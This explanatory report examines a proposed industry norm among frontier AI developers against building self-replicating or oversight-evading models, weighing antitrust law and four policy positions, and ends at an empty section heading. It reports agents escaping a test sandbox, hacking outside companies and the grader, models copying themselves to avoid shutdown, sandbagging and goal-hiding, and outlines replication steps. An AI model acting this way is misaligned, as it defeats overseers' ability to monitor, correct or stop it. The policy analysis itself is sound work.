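# Industry norms against competing on dangerous AI capabilities: self-replication, evasion of oversight and antitrust law

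## What the norm would forbid, and what forms it can take

Frontier developers are the few companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (xAI in older documents), and they compete for customers, investors and staff largely on what their models can do. A capability norm is a shared expectation that developers will not build, sell or advertise a named dangerous capability, so they would no longer compete on it.

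Two capabilities directly affect whether people can keep control of a model. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, obtain the resources to run there and keep running without human permission. Evasion of oversight is a model's ability to avoid monitoring, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it.

### Why developers race

The market quickly rewards whoever currently has the best model. When Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked the slowdown to a period when the company's models compared less well with its rivals'. Investors have also paid in advance for progress. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed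 years ahead.

A developer that stops alone loses ground, and another company may build the dangerous model anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem in terms of game theory: each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this mathematically and finds that removing the labs' contest for the prize, before changing anything else, closes more than ninety percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between labs that race and labs that act jointly. The model is about the speed of development in general, though, not about leaving out one capability.

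AI companies can compete without competing on every capability. Airlines compete on fares, routes and punctuality, but none tries to win passengers by accepting a higher risk of crashing. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, compared the two industries in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026): "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures." Airlines also have regulators who can ground them, so the comparison describes the aim of a capability norm better than the means of achieving it.

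### Autonomous replication

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable hardware can run the model. While the weights are only on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the model by switching those servers off. A model capable of autonomous replication could put a second copy somewhere else, and that copy would keep running after the original was shut down. Stopping it would require finding the machine, working out who controlled it and getting it switched off, perhaps in another country. The copy could make more copies in the meantime.

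An early and influential version of the idea comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They examined whether AI agents, meaning models connected to tools that let them act on a computer, could "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges". They called this combination of abilities autonomous replication and adaptation. Acquiring resources and adapting matter as much as copying. Copying a file is easy, but a copy that cannot pay for its server or recover from a fault will not last long.

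Companies have since set different thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve company policies by a non-profit that tests AI models, describes a model that spreads across servers, manages its own deployment and earns revenue to sustain itself. OpenAI adds resistance to shutdown, along with illegal acts that together amount to severe harm. Magic, a company that builds coding models, asks whether a model could support itself through cybercrime and multiply without limit "if given access to its own weights and prompted to do so". This test assumes the model already has its weights, which good security might prevent. A model could therefore cross Magic's threshold and still be unable to leave the company's servers.

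In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly aligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He is arguing for a slowdown, and others may put the date much later. A botnet is still a fair comparison for how hard such a system would be to stop, since defenders have to clean one up machine by machine. BGR quoted an abstract in which researchers reported that systems under test had already copied themselves to avoid shutdown, and warned of "an uncontrolled population of AIs".

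### Evasion of oversight

Self-replication makes an AI system harder to shut down because people would have to switch off every copy. Evasion of oversight interferes earlier, with the people and software that would notice a reason to shut the system down. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. A system may recognise the setting in which it is running, manipulate what its monitors see, or damage the control mechanisms directly. Manipulation here includes sandbagging, or underperforming on a test to hide a capability.

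Google DeepMind's published policy, which METR excerpts, describes two illustrative levels of this risk. At the lower level, a model is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that without extra safeguards the company cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. At the higher level, the company cannot rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

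According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its own agents had broken out of a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Amodei, the agents also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance and attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

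People can lose control of AI systems without any of this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) follows the International AI Safety Report in distinguishing active loss of control, in which systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until nobody can follow them. A norm against evasion of oversight would cover only the active kind, so a company that let its models run the business without checking their decisions would not be breaking it.

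A capability also does no harm merely by existing. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* scores a model separately for misaligned motives, operational capability and weakened control, then multiplies the three scores, so a score near zero on any of them keeps the result low. By this measure, a model that could replicate itself poses little danger if it shows no tendency to do so and is closely monitored. One objection is that motives are the hardest of the three to measure. Anthropic concedes something close to this in its share prospectus, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company says that its models can now get around some safety methods more easily, for instance by hiding their goals, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

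### What customers want

Almost nobody wants to buy a model that escapes its owner's control. Anthropic's prospectus treats this as a liability, listing models "operating outside of our intended controls" among the risks to investors. According to Nolan, it also warns that there may be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The abilities an AI agent needs to replicate itself sell very well. A retailer that hires an agent to look after its website overnight, for example, wants it to work unattended for hours, open and pay for new servers when traffic rises, and restart whatever has crashed. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes similar work among METR's early test tasks for replication, which included setting up a freely available language model on a rented Amazon server and writing a script that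 restarts an agent whenever its machine reboots. These are ordinary cloud jobs, and the hazard differs from the retailer's service in whose account the agent uses and whether anyone gave it permission.

Microsoft's policy rates a model as high risk for autonomy if, among other things, it can complete a range of general tasks worth several days of human labour and correct its own errors along the way. Many business customers would want a model with these abilities. A norm against only the finished dangerous capability would cost a developer few sales, but a norm that also covered the abilities that it depends on would cost a great many.

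### Having, training, releasing, advertising

A norm could forbid developers from having a model with the capability, training for the capability on purpose, releasing a model that has it, or advertising it. People who say a capability should be "off the table" do not always specify which of these they mean, and the four prohibitions would place very different burdens on developers.

A ban on having the capability is the strictest form, because it applies however the capability arose. Developers do not choose every skill their models acquire. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned on its own to find and exploit long-hidden security flaws in widely used software, Axios reported. Kinniment and colleagues already expected in 2023 that further training could produce much more competent agents even if it was not aimed at replication. A developer could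 therefore break the ban unintentionally and find out only by testing. It would then have to retrain the model, withhold it from use or stop development. Eight of the twelve policies in METR's survey contain conditions for halting development, though these mostly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

A ban on deliberate training is less strict. Developers can control what they train for, but an outsider could check compliance only by looking at the training data and the behaviour that training rewards. The ban also would not cover capabilities that emerge by accident, so a company might train a model hard for unattended cloud work and excuse its ability to replicate as a side effect.

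A ban on release keeps the capability from customers and thieves who would exploit it, unless they have access to the company's own machines. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment. A ban on release would not have prevented the July breakout, which began inside a developer's testing environment. It also doesn't cover models used inside the company. Anthropic states in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research.

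Advertising is the easiest of the four to police, because advertisements are public, and the easiest to give up, because there are hardly any buyers. A promise not to advertise could still make a small difference if developers began to publish scores for unsupervised survival as they now do for coding.

Early company promises on self-replication were milder than these bans and required only testing. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of September 2023 committed companies to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. The list of matters deserving "significant attention" included "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". The commitment covered only major public releases of models more powerful overall than the company's current best. A call for prohibition came from outside the industry in March 2024,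 when Western and Chinese scientists meeting in Beijing proposed "red lines" for AI development that included a ban on self-duplicating AI, according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024).

### From separate policies to a statute

Companies can bind themselves to a norm loosely or tightly. The loosest form is a set of separate public policies. A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most such policies rest on capability thresholds, the levels at which the company must add safeguards or stop. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, only Magic's listed autonomous replication by that name as a covered threat. OpenAI listed it, along with "undermining safeguards", as a research category, separate from the capabilities for which it set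 thresholds. All twelve policies provided for their own revision, and a company can withdraw a commitment of this kind without any other company's agreement. By July 2026 the largest companies had weakened key commitments, according to a Future of Life Institute report covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

When several companies sign a joint statement, a retreat from it is more conspicuous. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of the chipmaker Nvidia and five model developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The companies agreed to put internal controls in place, work with an "independent external auditor" and set up board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*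 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast labs develop AI.

Companies can still use the same words for different practices, and a common technical standard would prevent this by specifying the tests and the pass marks. At the end of 2025, xAI's policy on loss of control used a threshold from an honesty test, under which it would deploy a system if the dishonesty rate stayed below one in two. Google DeepMind was looking at stealth and situational awareness. If both companies announced that their models had passed, a reader could not tell which model was harder to control. The 2023 commitments already included a promise to join a forum for developing shared standards.

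Contracts with a shared auditor add an outside check on compliance. Each company would sign with the same outside body and give it access, and the companies would not need to promise one another anything. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would provide that access. Teams of outsiders would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would examine training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic has committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, ABC News reported. If each company chose its own evaluators, though, judgements might differ from firm to firm.

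Under a binding mutual agreement, the companies would owe the duty to each other, and a breach would bring a penalty or release the other companies from the agreement. One market-leading developer has taken a partial step toward this. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This statement expresses an expectation rather than a contractual duty, and it concerns the pace of development rather than a single capability. Agreements among competitors also raise questions under antitrust law, the law against collusion and monopoly.

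A statute binds companies whether or not they agree to it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. The law makes a company's own policy legally binding but leaves the company considerable freedom in writing it. The order from weak to strong is therefore only rough, because a demanding auditor with real access might constrain a developer more than a statute that requires it to follow its own rules.

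### Leaving something out, or slowing everything down

Much of the 2026 argument has been about a wider proposal, a pace agreement that would slow or pause frontier development as a whole, including work that nobody considers dangerous in itself. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". As quoted by Fortune (2026), it asks the US government to back international work on the means to "deliberately pace the frontier". The statement does not request a pause; as The Decoder observed, the signatories want the ability to brake if they need it. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors.

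An agreement to limit the pace of AI development would affect the core of a developer's business, whereas a promise not to build models that escape their owners would not. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a statement that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it will not slow frontier development on its own. Amodei similarly considers a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI" the most feasible international agreement, followed by testing before release and then a speed limit. He had governments and biological weapons in mind, so his ranking applies to companies and self-replication only by analogy. Still, a developer's refusal to slow down unilaterally is weak evidence that it would break a narrower promise.

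A capability norm becomes a pace agreement if the ability to replicate arises as a by-product of general skill, because a ban on having that ability would then, past some level of skill, ban any further progress. Rules on training or release mostly avoid this problem, but they allow the capability to exist within the company that developed it.

To make such a norm credible, rivals must first be able to say what it covers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the existing definitions of loss of control and did not find enough agreement for policymakers to act on. Two prominent definitions, both quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), differ on a basic point. The European Union's Code of Practice refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, while the International AI Safety Report adds that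 there must be "no clear path to regaining control". Other open questions are whether any test could distinguish a model that might escape from one that is merely good at running servers, and whether a developer that found the capability in its best model weeks before a rival's launch would hold the model back. Rivals will also ask what the promises made since 2023 achieved, and their lawyers will ask whether a court would treat the agreement as collusion. Both the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord anticipated legislation, but a norm that seemed to be working could either bring a law closer or give legislators a reason to wait.

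## Four positions on whether rival companies should agree

Sam Altman thinks AI companies can start holding back now, under current law. Dario Amodei also wants them to coordinate but believes some of this needs the government's permission first. Competition advocates and members of the Trump administration distrust any pact among the market leaders, whatever its stated purpose. A loose group of researchers, lab employees and campaigners doubts that anything short of binding rules will hold.

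Almost all of the people who hold these positions are arguing about a pace agreement. Few mention autonomous replication by name, and those who fear losing control of AI usually want to slow all frontier development rather than rule out one capability. Their arguments about pace often apply to a capability norm too, but sometimes lead to a different conclusion.

### Companies can act now

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, and Altman answered within a day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He added that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." Altman and Amodei disagreed about government permission. Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without risking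 a collusion case, but Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026).

The simplest argument on Altman's side is that a company that slows itself down makes no agreement with anyone. OpenAI paused its own model training in July after its agents broke out of their testing environment, Axios reported. No court or regulator had to approve the pause. A developer could withhold its newest model in the same way if it found that the model could replicate itself.

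Altman accepts that companies will give something up by shifting attention to safety, but he said this was worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies are developing increasingly capable AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). This reason is commercial as well as moral, because a company that sells to banks and governments needs them to trust AI in general, and a rival's accident could lose it business. He also insists that pacing does not mean stopping, so companies would be expected to give up less.

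Rivals can also talk to each other. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The talks therefore began before Amodei's essay appeared, and without a waiver. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks the law leaves more room for this than the companies suppose. In *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he writes that existing avenues for collective safety work offer different degrees of protection and oversight. But "safety work" covers a wide range of conduct, and a lawyer might approve a shared test for self-replication and still tell clients never to discuss release dates.

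*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, gives this position some theoretical support. It describes AI safety as a collective action problem, the same kind of problem that keeps developers racing, but argues that rivals can cooperate in the right circumstances. It identifies five conditions that help: the companies trust one another to cooperate, all of them gain a good deal if they do, none loses much by cooperating while a rival does not, none gains much by refusing, and all of them suffer if everyone refuses.

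Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were writing about responsible development in general, which is closer to a capability norm than to a pace agreement. Their conditions suggest that a capability norm would be easier to keep. Hardly anyone wants to buy a model that escapes its owner's control, so a developer gains little by building one while its rivals hold back, and loses few sales by being the only one to abstain. Under a pace agreement, by contrast, a developer that keeps training while the others slow down may take their customers. Trust is difficult under both, because no company can see inside another's data centres.

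Askell, Brundage and Hadfield proposed remedies that companies can adopt without a statute. Companies can work together on shared research and engineering problems, open more of their development to outside scrutiny, and reward those who meet high safety standards. They can also correct false beliefs about each other. A company that wrongly assumes its rivals are reckless has a reason to become reckless itself, so accurate information about other labs' work could slow a race that none of them wanted.

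A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and its rivals cannot hold it to the pause. Public declarations also carry a legal risk. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI, in a complaint based on the companies' public statements.

Altman's comments were all about the pace of development. After the July breakout, he said on a podcast that development might have to slow so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported. His most concrete promise, to give outside evaluators employee-like access, would be just as useful for checking whether companies follow a capability norm.

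### Coordination needs legal protection first

Amodei regards a company's own commitments as only the beginning, and his September essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as it can be verified. The law is an obstacle to the second step, because some of the forms of coordination that would do most for pacing "are legally challenging, and will require government support", he writes.

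He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI systems now do much of the work of building the next generation, and he fears that this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the result. The second is the July breakout. Its agents did little economic damage, but he argues that a more capable group with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He does not treat the breakout as one company's failure, and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

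Amodei now favours slowing down, but he thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, so researchers had little to study. He compares studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the faults that safety researchers want to understand, and he believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. This is a claim about how fast researchers would make progress, and he does not estimate what they would find.

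If one company slows down alone, its competitors gain on it. Amodei wants the slowdown coordinated so that developers get the time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". To arrange this, competitors would have to discuss how fast each of them is moving, which antitrust lawyers would see as among the most suspect conversations competitors can have. He therefore asked for a narrow waiver so that the conversations themselves would not be an offence. Constantin reported that governments would only need to permit the conversations, not take part in them. In 2023 Anthropic had asked regulators only for guidance on what safety coordination existing law already allowed.

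A contributor to Lawfare makes the legal case in more detail, arguing that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust law discourages frontier developers from collaborating on safety, and that policymakers could fix this by protecting cooperation more clearly. Perceived uncertainty matters because a company's lawyers advise on what a plaintiff might allege, so a cautious developer may stay away from a meeting that a court would eventually have approved. The contributor concentrates on a coordinated pause because it presents the difficulty "in its sharpest form". The difficulty would presumably be milder for a norm against self-replication.

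Anthropic had described the conditions for such a pause in June, when its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement. The essay reported that Anthropic's engineers were on average shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a rough measure, since a model can write a lot of code without making research eight times faster. The essay acknowledged that AI systems could not yet design and train their own successors unaided. It warned that this ability "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and that people would then depend far more on being able to secure and monitor the systems.

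They supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions. Each condition addresses a worry about being overtaken. Small labs could pause without affecting the race, so well-resourced ones must agree. An American pause would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so the agreement must cover several countries. Anthropic has also said that the other companies' restraint would have to be verifiable. These conditions make the offer safe for Anthropic and very hard for anyone to take up. Amodei wrote in November, in his second essay on pacing, that he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He uses "pacing" to mean something milder, in which companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they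 have.

Both the Institute and Amodei are therefore discussing the overall pace of development. The common safety standards in Amodei's plan come closest to a capability norm, since rivals could use them to agree not to release a model that can replicate itself without permission. He calls only "some forms" of coordination legally difficult, and he is referring to pacing. A reader can accept his whole argument for a waiver and still think that a narrow norm wouldn't need one.

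He also believes that companies influence each other without any agreement, which he calls the "race to the top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in that practice. If this works, it would help a capability norm, because engineers could refuse to join a lab that trained models to escape. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but doubts the broader strategy, because Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to have this influence, and staying there induces others to race harder for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

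### Agreements among the leaders threaten competition

Those who put competition first argue that an agreement among AI developers to slow down would have much the same effects as one among steelmakers, even if everyone who signed it was sincere. If four steelmakers agreed to build new furnaces more slowly for the sake of worker safety, their customers would wait longer for better steel, the price of existing steel would hold up, and none of the four would have to fear being overtaken by another. They add that rivalry itself protects the public, because it gives customers somewhere else to go and gives each company a reason to find fault with the others' products.

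Some senior officials hold this view. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, objects to agreements among the leading labs on these grounds. The Trump administration has accused the labs of "moat-digging". A moat is investors' slang for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, made a related complaint that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", according to Fortune (2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles is the American driver-licensing office, known for queues and paperwork. Sacks was objecting to regulation rather than to a private pact, but he shared the suspicion that established companies can bear a burden that would put a newcomer out of business.

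Antitrust campaigners on the left reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call Big AI's request for an exemption "a ruse". They would let companies keep talking about safety, and they offer a way to structure the talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". But they oppose exempting the largest companies from antitrust law in the meantime. Sacks wants less government and Hanley and Rao want more, so the two sides probably could not agree on any policy beyond refusing the exemption.

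The commercial position of the companies proposing restraint adds to the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf, who writes about the public statements of technology executives, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. The company was preparing to go public, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf grants that Amodei's worry is genuine, but a slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would still benefit whoever was ahead.

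Strict rules would burden smaller developers most. Critics say that the proposals from Amodei and OpenAI are designed partly to entrench the leading companies against smaller rivals, as Mills reported in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses, sides with the critics. His company would gain from rules that left it alone, so he has an interest, as Amodei does. But the argument about unequal burdens doesn't depend on Gomez. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that strict rules would require, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed, while a young company would have to hire them before it had much revenue.

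Amodei has replied to the charge of regulatory capture, the bending of public rules to suit the companies they govern. He thinks Silicon Valley libertarians see every regulation as a brake that ends in capture, while people outside that circle see regulation as a limit on corporate power. His own answer is that "it's complicated" and depends on what the rules contain. He says Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". This distinction between rules is fair, though Sacks's comparison and the word "moat" leave it out. A speed limit that applied only to frontier companies would let others catch up, while an expensive licence required of every developer would protect the companies already in the lead.

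These objections are to slowing down and to the exemption, and they are much weaker against a norm that covers only a narrow capability. If the leading companies agree not to release models that copy themselves to other people's servers, no buyer pays more and no start-up loses its market, because customers never wanted such models. The agreement could still harm competition if the leading companies also define the forbidden capability. They could define it so broadly that it includes ordinary cloud agents, or require a test so expensive that only they could run it. Either could keep a small company from launching a cheap, highly independent agent.

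Someone can oppose an antitrust exemption and still support cooperation between rivals. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needed special protection. One answer it put to them was that no exemption is needed, because existing antitrust principles can already recognise genuine and narrowly tailored cooperation. A promise to leave out one dangerous capability would fit the description "narrowly tailored" more easily than the agreement in the question, which is close to a pace agreement.

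### Only binding rules will hold

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by employees of the frontier developers, says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. It adds that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of the whole frontier deliberately. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Both companies endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. If people this senior cannot choose the speed of their own companies, a rule that applies to all the companies looks like the natural remedy.

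The letter's signatories asked for the tools to set the pace, but they did not ask for a law, and they left open who would use the tools and under what authority. Some would not wait for the government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing the coordination mechanisms voluntarily. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel unable to slow down alone, but much weaker evidence that they think only a law would work.

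Karpf goes further than the employees. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and concludes that the industry cannot police itself. He notes that Amodei, though very concerned about the danger, was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator from METR, the testing organisation Amodei suggests, could discover that a model had copied itself to an outside server and tell the public, but could not fine the company or order it to stop.

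Publicity is still useful. Anthropic gives its evaluators the right to publish what they find, and a damaging report could frighten customers and investors. That might be enough to deter a company from developing self-replication, since it has little to gain from the capability and a lot to lose from bad publicity. But a company that broke a promise about the pace of development could tell its investors it had done so to get ahead, and some of them would be pleased.

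Leading by example can also fall short even when rivals follow. Mowshowitz considers the standard that Anthropic wants other companies to meet "still woefully inadequate", and observes that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests. He is criticizing frontier development as a whole, and a company could do everything he objects to while keeping a promise never to release a self-replicating model.

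In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause large experiments. Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed it, but no company paused. When Anthropic itself raised the possibility of a pause in June 2026, the institute warned in its *Statement* (2026) that "we are approaching a runaway to superintelligence" and pointed out that companies had not heeded its earlier request. The failure of 2023 shows that AI companies do not stop because outsiders ask them to. It is a less reliable guide to 2026, when the heads of three leading developers had said publicly that they wanted to slow down.

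Campaigners for a treaty want governments to bind each other as well as the companies. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, drafted such an agreement in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and prohibited research toward superintelligence. Because the parties would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. The agreement is far stricter than anything Altman or Amodei proposes, and its drafters conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist.

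Binding rules may come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI progress. Four years ago, he writes, AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and now they do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. If he is right that a group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, a treaty opened for negotiation now would probably come too late to prevent it. This is a strong reason to begin with voluntary measures, although they may not last until a treaty is in place.

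A national law could come sooner, and Amodei now wants one. In November he proposed federal legislation with five elements, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. He asked Congress to let the states go further in most areas. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but adds that liability is not enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up". A company cannot pay compensation for a disaster large enough to destroy it. This is especially true of a disaster caused by a model that has copied itself beyond anyone's reach, since the damage would continue after the company had run out of money.

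### People who hold parts of two positions

Amodei holds three of these positions. He asked for a waiver in September and for legislation in November, and in the meantime he kept making promises on Anthropic's behalf. The latest is to wait fourteen days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said the delay could get longer. Two weeks is a small sacrifice, but Anthropic is making it before any rival has agreed to match it, which is the kind of step Altman says companies can take.

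Altman wants more than voluntary action and has proposed an international forum led by the United States and modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, Axios reported. It would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and those who refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, prefers a standards body that the industry funds and the federal government oversees, with reviews that start as voluntary and could later become compulsory. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model's release from the agency's first day. All three accept public authority over the most powerful models, but they differ on how soon that authority should be able to block them and on whether companies or officials should write the standards.

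Hanley and Rao reject the exemption, as Ferguson and the administration do, but they accept that rivals will hold safety talks, and they try to make those talks respectable. On the talks, they are closer to Altman than to Sacks.

### Where the disagreement is factual

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much innovation a country should give up for safety. Much of the rest is about questions that evidence could settle. Few of the people involved have addressed all of these questions directly, and fewer have done so for a norm against competing on specific capabilities, so several entries below are inferences from their arguments about the pace of AI development.

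| Factual question | Act now | Legal protection first | Threat to competition | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone define and test the forbidden capability? | Well enough for companies to begin testing | Yes, if evaluators work inside the company | A loose definition could exclude rivals' products | Yes, but a failed test needs consequences |
| Would a company keep its promise when breaking it pays? | More likely if it gives up little by doing so | Only if it can verify that rivals do the same | Yes, if restraint also protects its lead | Not for long without penalties |
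| What does the record show? | Companies have paused and held talks unprompted | Good practice at one lab spreads to others | Leaders favour rules that they can afford | Companies ignore requests and drop commitments |
| What does antitrust law allow? | A good deal of joint safety work | Too little certainty for talks about pace | Safety talks, but no special licence for the leaders | Less important once government sets the rule |
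| What would a norm do to legislation? | Give lawmakers a working model | Prepare companies for a law they support | Let the leaders shape the law | Possibly give lawmakers an excuse to wait |

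## Can the forbidden capabilities be defined and tested?

Two companies could both promise never to release a model capable of autonomous replication and mean different things by it. One might test whether its model can copy its own files and run the copy on the same machine, while the other might test whether its model can leave the machine, pay for a server elsewhere and still be running a month later. The first company would hold back models that the second would sell. Researchers have published tests near both ends of this range, which is largely why their results have seemed to contradict each other.

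This evidence is about particular capabilities, so it is directly relevant to a capability norm. Supporters of a pace agreement also use some of it, especially the containment failures of 2026.

### Four steps to a surviving copy

To replicate, a model needs a copy of its own weights, which a careful developer keeps secure. It also needs computing power, and usually money to pay for it. It has to install itself on the new machine and start working there. Then it has to stay in operation despite crashes, bills coming due and attempts to remove it.

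A tester can score each step separately or make the model do them in sequence. Separate scores show where a model gets stuck, but a good average overstates how often it would complete the whole sequence. If a model succeeds at each of the four steps 60 percent of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete all four in about 13 percent of attempts (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The real figure could be higher, since a model can try again after a failure, or lower, since outside a test it would also have to go unnoticed.

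### Copying files and surviving online

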